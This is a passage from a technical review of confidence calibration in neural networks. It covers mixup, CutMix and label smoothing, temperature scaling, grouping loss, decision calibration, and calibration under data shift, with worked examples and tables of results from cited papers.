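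$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Suppose λ is 0.7, the first image shows a cat, and the second shows a dog. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat image and 100 in the dog image becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, and the loss on this blend is lowest when the network outputs those probabilities.

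Mixup draws the weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, all values of λ are equally likely, and the heavier image has an average weight of 0.75. With α = 0.2, most blends are close to one of the two originals, and that average is about 0.90. As α shrinks toward zero, mixup approaches ordinary training.

*CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) pastes part of one image into another instead of blending the two. It cuts a rectangle at a random position out of one image, fills the hole with the same region of another, and splits the label by area. For λ = 0.6, the rectangle's sides are √0.4, or about 63%, of the image's sides, so it covers 40% of the area. A dog photograph with a patch from a cat photograph is then labelled 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat.

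Mixup and CutMix both raise accuracy. In Yun and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the error was 23.7% without either method, 22.6% with mixup and 21.4% with CutMix.

### Two sources of better calibration

Augmentation can close the gap between confidence and accuracy by lowering confidence or raising accuracy. Accuracy rises when the network can no longer rely on memorised images. The original mixup paper shows this with CIFAR-10 training sets in which random labels replaced half the true ones. An ordinary network ended up fitting more than 99% of the false labels and had a test error of 44.6%. With very strong mixup (α = 32), the network fitted only about 14% of the false labels and had a test error of 12.7%.

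The soft labels lower confidence. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) proves that mixup amounts to shrinking every image and label towards the average of the training set, then adding random noise with mean zero. If all classes are equally common, shrinking the labels is the same as label smoothing, with a strength equal to one minus the average weight of the heavier image. Mixup with α = 0.2 therefore includes smoothing of about 0.10, and α = 1 includes smoothing of 0.25, which is well above the usual range.

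But mixup changes the image along with the label. Most of the uncertainty it teaches is about blended images, which the network won't encounter in use. A network that learned to predict the blending proportions perfectly would still assign a probability of 1 to "cat" for an unblended photograph of a cat. Real networks evidently don't separate blended and unblended images so cleanly, since mixup also lowers their confidence on ordinary photographs.

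Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, tested which of the two sources mattered more. They blended images as usual but gave each blend the one-hot label of the image with more weight. This kept most of the variety but eliminated the improvement in calibration.

### Early results on calibration

That paper was the first to study mixup's effect on calibration, and it reported improvements on image and text datasets. But the improvement depended on the strength of the mixing, which α controls. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ECE was 2.3 percentage points with ordinary training, 1.9 with mixup at α = 0.4 and 10.0 at α = 1. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.9 points with ordinary training, 3.5 at α = 0.5 and 9.1 at α = 1. The networks with α = 1 were underconfident but almost as accurate as those with weaker mixup, so an engineer tuning α for accuracy alone could easily miss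 the difference in calibration.

Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested whether confidence fell on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and used its confidence to tell these classes from unfamiliar ones. Mixup raised the AUROC only slightly on this test, from 0.81 to 0.83, but from 0.73 to 0.96 when the unfamiliar inputs were random noise, which is an easy case. Temperature scaling scored only 0.56 and 0.54 on the two tests, which is surprising because it usually changes the order of confidences very little.

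Later results were less favourable. Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, averaged ECE over several deep networks on each of five datasets. Mixup cut it from 11.6 to 3.7 points on CIFAR-100 but raised it on the other four, including from 2.4 to 14.2 on bird photographs and from 2.1 to 18.1 on car photographs. They suggest that the CIFAR-100 classes may blend into each other in the linear way that mixup assumes. A simpler explanation, which also fits label smoothing, is that the CIFAR-100 networks started out very overconfident, so lowering their confidence helped, while the bird and car networks had little overconfidence to remove.

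In *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021) prove that mixup improves calibration in some high-dimensional settings. Their theory concerns linear models and Gaussian data, so it does not establish how mixup affects a deep network that is already close to calibrated.

### Mixup in an ensemble

In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found that combining mixup with ensembles can worsen calibration, even though each improves it alone. They tested deep ensembles of four separately trained networks and BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer resources because its four members share most of their weights. The table gives ECE in percentage points for a wide residual network.

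| Training | BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10 | BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mixup | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 6.4 | 9.7 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| Mixup chosen class by class | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| AugMix | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

Mixup made all four ensembles more accurate. BatchEnsemble's accuracy on CIFAR-100, for example, rose from 81.9% to 83.1%. But mixup also left the ensembles' confidence far too low. Members trained with mixup are already underconfident, and averaging their predictions lowers confidence further wherever they disagree. Wen and colleagues found the same problem with label smoothing.

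After each pass through the training data, their remedy compares accuracy with average confidence for each class on validation images. In the next pass, it applies mixup only to classes where confidence is at least as high as accuracy. On CIFAR-10, cats and dogs received mixup in more than 80% of the passes, and cars and ships in fewer than 10%. The remedy kept nearly all the gain in accuracy and repaired BatchEnsemble's calibration, but it worked only partly for deep ensembles.

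AugMix, which doesn't change labels, combined well with ensembles on CIFAR-10. Wen and colleagues conclude that soft labels cause the problem. Their explanation doesn't account for the deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, where AugMix raised ECE from 2.1 to 5.1 points.

### Comparison after temperature scaling

All these ECE figures depend heavily on each network's average confidence, which a single temperature can correct. Applying temperature scaling to every network before comparing them shows whether a method does more than change that average, because any remaining difference comes from how confidence varies between cases. Thulasidasan and colleagues left temperature scaling out of their main calibration comparison because, they said, it generally produces well-calibrated scores anyway.

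Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, made the comparison with four sizes of ResNet, four image datasets and three strengths of mixup. Before scaling, mixup had a lower ECE than ordinary training in 29 of the 48 cases. After scaling, it had a higher ECE in 39 of them. Averaged over the four networks, the results in percentage points were:

| Dataset | Ordinary, unscaled | Mixup α = 0.1, unscaled | Mixup α = 1, unscaled | Ordinary, scaled | Mixup α = 0.1, scaled | Mixup α = 1, scaled |
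|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 13.8 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 11.3 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.8 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 2.51 | 1.67 | 2.61 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.5 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 1.31 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, mixup at α = 1 appeared to reduce calibration error by 15 points, but scaling the ordinary network reduced it by 20. Weak mixup on CIFAR-100 is the clear exception, with a lower ECE after scaling than ordinary training for all four networks. Most of the other differences after scaling are under half a point, too small to matter to many users. The results are therefore stronger evidence that scaling can replace mixup's large improvements than that mixup does serious harm.

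To find the cause, Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of mixup separately. Mixing only the labels raised the scaled ECE on every dataset, by 0.6 to 1.6 points on average. Mixing only the images and keeping one-hot labels lowered it on three of the four datasets. These results fit the earlier experiment with one-hot labels on blended images. Soft labels produce most of the calibration improvement before scaling, but they also worsen calibration after it. Mixing only the images also lost much of mixup's gain in accuracy.

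They then tried to keep the blends but drop the soft labels. They blend the same two images twice, in different proportions, and assume that the network's outputs blend in the same proportions. If the first image has weight 0.8 in one blend and 0.3 in the other, with outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$, its own output should be about $1.4f_1 - 0.4f_2$. They train the network by comparing this reconstructed output with the image's one-hot label. In the version that keeps the two proportions far apart, average accuracy was 0.4 to 3.4 points higher than with ordinary training, and scaled ECE was slightly lower on all four datasets.

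Even after temperature scaling, ECE does not measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones, and mixup lowered AUROC in all seven of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons. Temperature scaling also needs labelled examples that resemble the cases the model will be used on. Without them, users have to rely on the unscaled confidence, and a well-chosen α could be a real help.

### Classes that overlap

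Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that in some situations no temperature is good enough. Suppose a task has 1,000 classes, and two breeds of dog look identical in some photographs. On such a photograph, an ordinary network that has memorised its training set will assign nearly all the probability to one breed, and which breed it is depends on the closest training images. Under the assumptions of the proof, the network assigns the other breed hardly more probability than it assigns to an unrelated class, such as teapots.

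A higher temperature could lower the first breed to its true probability of 50%, but it would spread the other 50% over the remaining 999 classes, leaving only 0.05% for the second breed. The KL divergence from the true probabilities would be about 3.5, compared with 0.09 for a network that gave the two breeds 70% and 30%. The same temperature would also lower confidence on photographs that clearly show one breed.

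The proof shows that this error grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, even with the best possible temperature. Chidambaram and Ge then analyze a version of mixup that blends d + 1 nearby examples at once, where d is the number of input dimensions. Points in the overlapping region then lie between training examples of both classes, so the network learns to divide its probability between the two classes, and the error stays bounded however many classes there are. The guarantee requires classes that don't overlap to be far apart. Blending d + 1 photographs would be impractical, but they conjecture that blending two is enough for real networks.

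Chidambaram and Ge created overlap by pairing classes and giving some images the label of the partner class. With half the labels in a class changed, the ordinary network had an ECE of 55 points on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling, against 18 for unscaled mixup. With no labels changed, the figures were 23 and 7. Wang and colleagues measured only 0.7 points for temperature-scaled ordinary networks on the same dataset. Chidambaram and Ge attribute such differences to their own training, which used no other regularisation and continued until the network fitted every training image.

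The temperatures also look badly fitted. A very high temperature gives all classes nearly equal probability, which on CIFAR-100 produces a cross-entropy loss of about ln 100, or 4.6. The scaled network's reported loss was 5.5 without any changed labels, so a much better temperature must have existed. In all nine image tests, scaling reduced the loss by only about 9%. The proof still holds because it assumes the best temperature, but the experiments provide little evidence of how much mixup improves on well-fitted temperature scaling.

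### When a blended label describes real ambiguity

The proof identifies a case in which a blended label is realistic. If two similar images have different labels because their classes overlap, an image between them is probably ambiguous too, and a split label is a fair estimate. But in a blend of an aeroplane and a frog, a viewer can see both objects, and the 0.7 in the label is the aeroplane's share of the blend, not how often such a picture would turn out to show an aeroplane. With CutMix, the label will be 40% cat even if the patch from the cat photograph contains only grass.

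Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, focus on the distance between the blended images. A blend of two distant images may fall outside both classes, or closer to a third class that isn't in its label. They prove a lower bound on the chance that a blend gets the wrong main label, which rises with the distance between the two classes. For an even blend of classes separated by half the largest distance in the data, the chance is at least 25%. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, blending only the closer half of the pairs in each batch produced better-calibrated networks than blending only the more distant half. Their own method blends similar images strongly and dissimilar ones weakly, and they report that it improves both accuracy and calibration.

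Mixup can also distort probabilities that ordinary training gets right. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with a single input that is either −1 or 1. The positive label occurs a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at 1. A logistic model trained without mixup recovers both frequencies exactly. Mixup adds blends of the two inputs, whose average labels lie on a straight line. The model's curve is slightly bent, so its best fit to the blends misses the true frequencies. If both inputs are equally common, the model's probability at 1 falls only from 0.750 to about 0.748, but the error could be larger where the true probabilities change more sharply between examples.

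*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) criticizes the images more than the labels, arguing that blended pixels and pasted fragments look so unlike real photographs that what a network learns from them about confidence transfers poorly to real use. It proposes mixing the content of two classes into one complete, realistic object and training on a label that reflects the mixture. An animal that looks partly like a cat and partly like a dog, for example, is much closer to the kind of image that causes real doubt. The label's accuracy still depends on how well the mixing procedure estimates that doubt, whereas the soft labels in Kohli's experiments came from people who had disagreed about real examples.

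## When calibrated confidence helps a decision and when it does not

Suppose a person can review a model's answer at a cost of r, an uncorrected error costs e, and a review always corrects the error. Accepting an answer with a probability of error P then costs Pe on average, and reviewing it costs r. Review is the cheaper choice when

$$P > \frac{r}{e}$$

If a review costs r = 1 and an error costs e = 10, a user should review every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong and accept only those with a confidence of at least 0.90. This assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 80%, the 10% threshold rises to r/(0.8e), or 12.5%.

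### What miscalibration costs

The rule needs a probability, so a user has to treat the model's confidence as the probability that it is right. The table applies the rule to the three forecasters from the opening section, with a review costing 1. All three are right on 95% of the 700 easy cases and 45% of the 300 hard ones. A's confidence is 0.80 on every case. B's is 0.95 on easy cases and 0.45 on hard ones, and C's is 0.99 on easy cases and 0.70 on hard ones.

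| Cost of an error | Confidence needed to skip review | Total cost, A | Total cost, B | Total cost, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 600 | 405 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 650 | 650 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,050 |

When an error costs 10, the result depends on how well a model's confidence separates easy cases from hard ones. With B or C, the user accepts the easy cases, where 35 errors cost 350, and reviews the hard ones at a cost of 300. C's overconfidence does no harm because its confidence is still above 0.90 on the easy cases and below 0.90 on the hard ones. With A, the user has to review every case.

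Calibration also matters when the loss from an error is 3. C's confidence implies a 30% chance of error on the hard cases, just under the limit of one third, so the user accepts them all. But 55% of them are wrong, which makes C no better than A. When the loss from an error is 50, C is much worse than A. Its confidence of 0.99 on the easy cases passes the threshold of 0.98, so the user accepts them, and the 35 errors among them produce a loss of 1,750.

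*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for this kind of loss in any choice between two actions. Let t be the confidence that the rule requires, c the actual accuracy at a given level of confidence, and e the error cost. In the review problem, miscalibration adds a loss of e|c − t| per case where it changes the decision, and none elsewhere. For C with an error cost of 3, the loss is 3 × |0.45 − 0.667|, or 0.65 per hard case. Over 300 cases the total is 195, which equals the difference between C and B.

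ECE does not depend on t, so it is a poor guide to this loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this on hate-speech detection, using six pretrained language networks, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. They recalibrated each network with isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy. An estimate based on their formula closely tracked how much recalibration improved the decisions (r² = 0.88). ECE and three similar measures were almost unrelated to the improvement.

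### A smoothed network behind a fixed threshold

Label smoothing interferes with any rule that uses a fixed confidence threshold. With a = 0.1 and ten classes, the training target for the correct class is 0.91. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the rule requires a confidence of 0.95, and a network that matches its target never reaches that level. Real networks exceed the target on some inputs, but the rule would still send most cases to review, including the safest ones.

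If 1,000 answers each have a 99% chance of being right, accepting them all would produce about ten errors and cost about 200. A perfect learner trained with smoothing would have a confidence of 0.901 on each, so the user would review them all at a cost of 1,000.

A temperature below 1, fitted on held-out data, can restore the confidence that smoothing removes. The user can also lower the threshold. The perfect learner outputs 0.865 when the true probability is 0.95, so a threshold of 0.95 should become 0.865. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold removes all the loss from miscalibration in a two-way choice, provided that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Both remedies need labelled data, and neither corrects the harm that smoothing does to the ranking of answers in real networks.

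An engineer who replaces one network with another can easily overlook this problem. If the old threshold stays, a smoothed network could send too many answers to reviewers even though it is slightly more accurate. The opposite replacement is more dangerous, because an overconfident network with a threshold of 0.865 would pass many answers that need review.

### Cases that share a confidence but not a risk

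Suppose a model has 80% confidence on two equally common kinds of case and is right on 95% of the first kind and 65% of the second. It is calibrated, since its average accuracy is 80%. But its confidence is 15 percentage points too low for the first kind and 15 too high for the second.

Grouping loss measures this hidden spread. Let S be the model's confidence, C the accuracy over all cases with that confidence, and Q the true probability that the answer to a particular case is right. Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected Brier score is then

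$$\mathbb{E}(S-Y)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(S-C)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(C-Q)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(Q-Y)^2}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Other proper scores split in the same way, with a different measure of distance. In the example, the Brier score of 0.16 is the sum of a calibration loss of zero, a grouping loss of 0.15², or 0.0225, and an irreducible loss of 0.1375. A better model could remove the grouping loss, but no adjustment based on the confidence alone can, because every case has the same confidence.

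*Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) describes grouping loss as the information about the outcome that is in the inputs but missing from the model's score. Meelis Kull and Peter Flach coined the term, but Tasche notes that Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler had already observed in 1977 that forecasts can be right on average at each stated probability and still be wrong for individual cases.

The penalty from grouping loss also depends on the threshold. A's total penalty exceeds B's by 195 when the penalty for an error is 3, by 525 when it is 5, by 350 when it is 10, and by nothing when it is 50. The difference is largest at 5 because the required confidence is then 0.80, exactly A's confidence, so a slightly better estimate for any case would settle what to do with it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) prove upper and lower bounds on this added penalty, which are also highest where calibrated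 confidence is close to the threshold.

### Estimating the hidden spread

Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows Q for a single photograph. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, instead estimate a lower bound:

1. Sort the test cases into 15 bins by confidence.
2. Within each bin, use half the cases to train a decision tree on the activity of the network's last hidden layer. The tree divides the bin into regions with different accuracies.
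3. Measure the accuracy of each region on the other half of the cases, and take the variance of these accuracies within each bin.
4. Subtract the variance expected by chance, and the part that arises because each bin mixes slightly different confidences.

The correction for chance matters because, in a region of 30 cases with 80% accuracy, chance alone contributes about 0.0055, which is more than the whole estimate for some networks.

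The estimate is a lower bound because the tree misses any variation inside its regions. In the example with accuracies of 95% and 65%, if each region contained 80% of one kind of case and 20% of the other, the regions' accuracies would be 89% and 71%, and the estimate would be 0.0081 instead of 0.0225.

They applied the method to released image networks trained on ImageNet. One test set, ImageNet-R, shows 200 of the ImageNet classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions. They also tested BART, a language network trained on five of the ten topics to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic.

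| Network and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss, at least | Grouping loss after recalibration, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-R | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT B-16, ImageNet-R | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-R | 20.4% | 0.057 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ordinary ImageNet | 82.1% | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
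| BART, unseen topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| BART, topics from training | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Both ConvNeXt networks had more grouping loss than calibration loss on ImageNet-R. This was unusual, since calibration loss was larger than the lower bound on grouping loss in 24 of the 27 networks tested there. But recalibration removed nearly all the calibration loss and left the grouping loss roughly unchanged. On photographs with artificial snow, ConvNeXt Large was almost perfectly calibrated, with a calibration loss of 0.002, but it had a grouping loss of at least 0.030, which a reliability diagram would not have shown.

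On ordinary ImageNet photographs and familiar topics, the method found little or no grouping loss. But it gives only a lower bound, so there may be more than it found, and even small values can matter when accuracy is high. At 95% accuracy, for instance, a forecaster that always reports 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475, so perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones could lower the score by at most that much.

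The 2022 paper also proves that recalibration leaves grouping loss unchanged if it keeps distinct confidences distinct. Merging two confidences with different accuracies raises grouping loss. For example, turning B into A would add 0.0525.

Reducing grouping loss requires information beyond the confidence. One method in the 2025 paper replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its bin and region. In the hate-speech tests, this improved decisions more than ordinary recalibration, but less than retraining the last layer or training a second model on top of the first. With boosted trees, the second model took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

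Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, instead use the hidden layer during training, penalising a network for making different predictions on examples that lie close together there. They prove that averaging two neighbours' confidences helps only when their true chances of being right differ less than the errors in their confidences do. Averaging cannot remove overconfidence that the neighbours share, so temperature scaling is still useful. In seven of eight image and tabular tests, their method had the lowest cross-entropy loss after scaling among the training methods they compared. Part of that gain probably came from higher accuracy.

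### Calibration for a particular set of decisions

A review rule uses only the confidence in the top answer, but many decisions also depend on the probabilities of the other classes. A doctor deciding whether to treat a skin lesion needs the combined probability of all the dangerous conditions, which may be wrong even if confidence in the most likely diagnosis is calibrated. A stricter standard would require every full set of class probabilities to match the true frequencies, but checking this takes an impractical amount of data when there are many classes.

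Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, introduced decision calibration, which requires only as much as a chosen set of decisions needs. Let ℓ be a user's loss and δ a rule that turns predicted probabilities into actions. The model is decision-calibrated for a set of losses if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell\bigl(\hat{Y}, \delta(\hat{p}(X))\bigr) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell\bigl(Y, \delta(\hat{p}(X))\bigr)$$

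for every loss in the set and every rule that is optimal for one of them. On the left, the outcome $\hat{Y}$ is drawn from the model's own probabilities $\hat{p}$; on the right, Y is the real outcome. The condition gives users two guarantees. They can't do better by switching to another rule in the set, and they can predict their average loss in advance.

C shows why the second guarantee matters. With an error cost of 10, its confidences lead to the same decisions as B's, but they imply a total cost of 370 (70 for errors on easy cases and 300 for reviews), while the actual cost is 650. A hospital that used C's confidences would make the right decisions but budget too little money for them.

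Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration of the top answer is equivalent to decision calibration for a user who either answers or says "I don't know" at a fixed penalty. Ordinary calibration therefore suits the review problem but guarantees little for the doctor. When the number of actions is limited, their algorithm repeatedly finds the decision rule with the largest gap between predicted and real outcomes, then adjusts the predictions to close that gap. On a seven-class set of skin images, it brought predicted losses closer to real ones than temperature scaling did, but the decisions improved only slightly. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) adds that checking decision calibration exactly is computationally hard even with two actions, although it does not need much data.

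More recently, researchers have looked for a single measure whose value limits how much any user can lose. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from Calibration Decision Loss, which Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu proposed in 2024. It is the most that any user could lose by trusting the probabilities, when the value of every outcome lies between 0 and 1. It is at most twice the exact ECE, so a low ECE limits the worst-case loss, even though ECE predicts the loss from a particular decision poorly.

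Calibration Decision Loss cannot be estimated reliably from a sample. If every prediction in the sample is slightly different, each has only one outcome, and someone who knew that outcome could always choose a better action. In one example, a perfectly calibrated model scores at least 1/9 on a sample of any size. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both limit the loss of users who act on the exact probabilities and approach zero on samples from calibrated models. They therefore have users round the probabilities before acting. Their new measure then limits the loss for every decision, with nearly the smallest possible estimation error. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) instead studies how users should adapt their actions when a model offers only a weaker calibration guarantee.

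None of these measures would count against A, because they compare a user's decisions with the best decisions possible from the same predictions, and A's single confidence does not allow better ones.

### Training noise and grouping loss

Zhu and colleagues blame grouping loss for the harm that label smoothing and similar methods do to error detection. Nobody appears to have tested this by estimating grouping loss in networks that differ only in their training noise. The 2022 estimates compare released designs, which differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of smoothing. For example, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet are both trained with label smoothing, but grouping loss on ImageNet-R was at least 0.036 for ConvNeXt Tiny and 0.015 for EfficientNet-B0.

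*On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) used AUROC to measure how smoothing and mixup affect separation. In one example, smoothing cut ECE from 4.8 to 3.9 points while AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.78. This result is consistent with higher grouping loss, but AUROC does not measure grouping loss itself.

Horowitz and Gal come closer by including label smoothing among the methods they compare and splitting the loss into a calibration part and a refinement part. But the refinement part combines grouping loss and irreducible loss, and it also tends to fall when a network gets more answers right. A smoothed network could lower it by gaining accuracy and still become worse at flagging its remaining errors.

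A direct test could apply the 2022 method to networks trained with different amounts of smoothing, using the hidden layer of a separate, unsmoothed network to define the regions for all of them. The method normally looks for regions in each network's own last hidden layer, where smoothing erases differences between examples of the same class. With that layer, the tree might find fewer regions in a smoothed network, and the estimated grouping loss might fall only because those differences were no longer visible there.

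## What happens to confidence when the data change

Suppose a network is right on 90% of familiar images, with an average confidence of 0.90. On images from a new source, its accuracy drops to 70%, but its average confidence falls only to 0.85. An engineer then subtracts 0.10 from every confidence.

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Confidence after the cut | Gap after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
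| Familiar | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| New source | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 | 0.75 | +0.05 |

The cut shrinks the gap on the new images from 0.15 to 0.05, but it uses no information about those images and makes the network underconfident on the old ones. Looking only at the new images would therefore give a false impression of robustness. If each source supplies half the cases, the average size of the gap is 0.075 both before and after the cut. The cut also leaves the ranking of cases by confidence unchanged, so it can't help a user decide which answers to check.

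An engineer who expects the data to change and can't collect new labels might still reasonably accept a uniform cut in confidence. It lowers the average squared gap, which is what counts in the Brier score, from 0.011 to 0.006. But ECE on shifted data alone cannot distinguish lower confidence everywhere from real sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs.

Hekler and colleagues found a similar pattern in released models. They tested three older image networks and three newer ones on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure. ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points for the older networks and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones. But the newer networks had started underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, had an ECE of 9.4 points on the original photographs, so its ECE on the new ones was at least 5.7. An older Vision Transformer started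 at 3.8 points and ended between 5.4 and 8.9, so it was possibly no worse than ConvNeXt on the new photographs.

Their explanation is that a shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the initial underconfidence. Cancellation can't be the full explanation, because the rise in confidence relative to accuracy was also smaller in the newer networks. Hekler and colleagues suspect that extensive pretraining on similar images helped. When they fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, ECE rose along with the error rate in every design, including the newer ones.

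### An early benchmark

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is an early large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. It covers networks trained on images, newsgroup posts and 37 million records of online advertising. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests use images distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The methods include temperature scaling fitted on unshifted data, Monte Carlo dropout with 128 passes, and ensembles of ten networks, but not label smoothing. For the 80 combinations of distortion and strength, the table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE, in percentage points, and the median Brier score, with each score summed over all classes.

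| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet Brier, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 0.667 |

Temperature scaling helped with a typical distortion but left large errors on the harder ones. It made calibration worse on the advertising data, where the shift replaced some of the categories in each record with random ones, raising median ECE from 9.7 to 11.3 points. The ensemble's ECE there was 10.0, no better than the ordinary network's, although its Brier score was the best of all the methods.

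Monte Carlo dropout's results on ImageNet show the risk of relying on ECE alone. Dropout cut the median ECE by more than half, but the median Brier score got worse, so the network probably lost more in accuracy or separation than it gained in calibration. Ovadia and colleagues rank dropout above temperature scaling overall, but on ImageNet it does better only on ECE. In Ferianc and colleagues' tests, dropout doubled ECE on corrupted images. They switched it off at prediction time, whereas Ovadia and colleagues averaged over many random passes, which lowers confidence wherever the passes disagree. The datasets and networks also differed, so this may not be the only reason for the conflicting results.

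The ensembles' advantage didn't come from size alone, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated on moderately or strongly distorted images. Five members gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. But ensembles still failed badly on inputs from classes they hadn't been trained on. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

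### Eight tasks with natural shifts

Digital blur and noise may poorly represent the data changes that occur in real use, so Roschewitz and colleagues chose tasks with natural shifts.

| Task | Classes | What changes in the shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 (photographs) | 17 | Subgroups within each class |
| Entity30 (photographs) | 30 | Subgroups within each class |
| iCam (wildlife cameras) | 182 | Location, class frequencies |
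| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs give way to paintings, sketches, clip art and other styles; class frequencies |
| CameLyon (tissue slides) | 2 | Staining |
| CXR (chest X-rays) | 2 | Scanner, patients, class frequencies |
| RETINA (images of the retina) | 5 | Scanner, patients, class frequencies |
| EMBED (mammograms) | 4 | Scanner |

For each task, the study used six designs trained from scratch and four or five pretrained ones that were fine-tuned. Repeating this with five training losses gave 420 models in total. The losses were ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss, an entropy penalty, and label smoothing combined with the entropy penalty.

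Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. The penalty rewards spread by subtracting a multiple b of the entropy from the loss:

$$L = -\log q_{\text{label}} - b\,H(q), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

Like smoothing, the penalty pulls the output towards equal probabilities. It adds $b\,q_{\max}(\log q_{\max} + H)$ to the gradient on the top logit. This term depends only on the network's own output, so the penalty pulls equally hard on right and wrong answers with the same probabilities, whereas smoothing pulls harder on the right ones. The combined loss includes both effects, so it should still damage the ranking somewhat.

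Roschewitz and colleagues set the smoothing strength to 0.05 and b to 0.1 for every task. They chose these values for the best average calibration on familiar data, without using the shifted test sets. In models trained from scratch without later correction, combining smoothing with the entropy penalty gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score in six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither method did this reliably alone.

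Once the confidences were corrected using held-out data, no training loss consistently beat cross-entropy. With nearly every correction method, the losses did not differ significantly on shifted data. The combined loss is therefore mainly useful when the confidences can't be corrected. Under shift, its uncorrected confidences did not differ significantly from those the best corrections produced.

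In five of the eight tasks, methods with better calibration on shifted data tended to have worse calibration on familiar data, as one would expect from a general reduction in confidence.

### Calibration with unrelated images

The corrections that worked best on shifted data used a held-out set to which Roschewitz and colleagues had added photographs of textures unrelated to any of the tasks. They gave each texture a label that assigned equal probability to every class, then fitted the temperature as usual.

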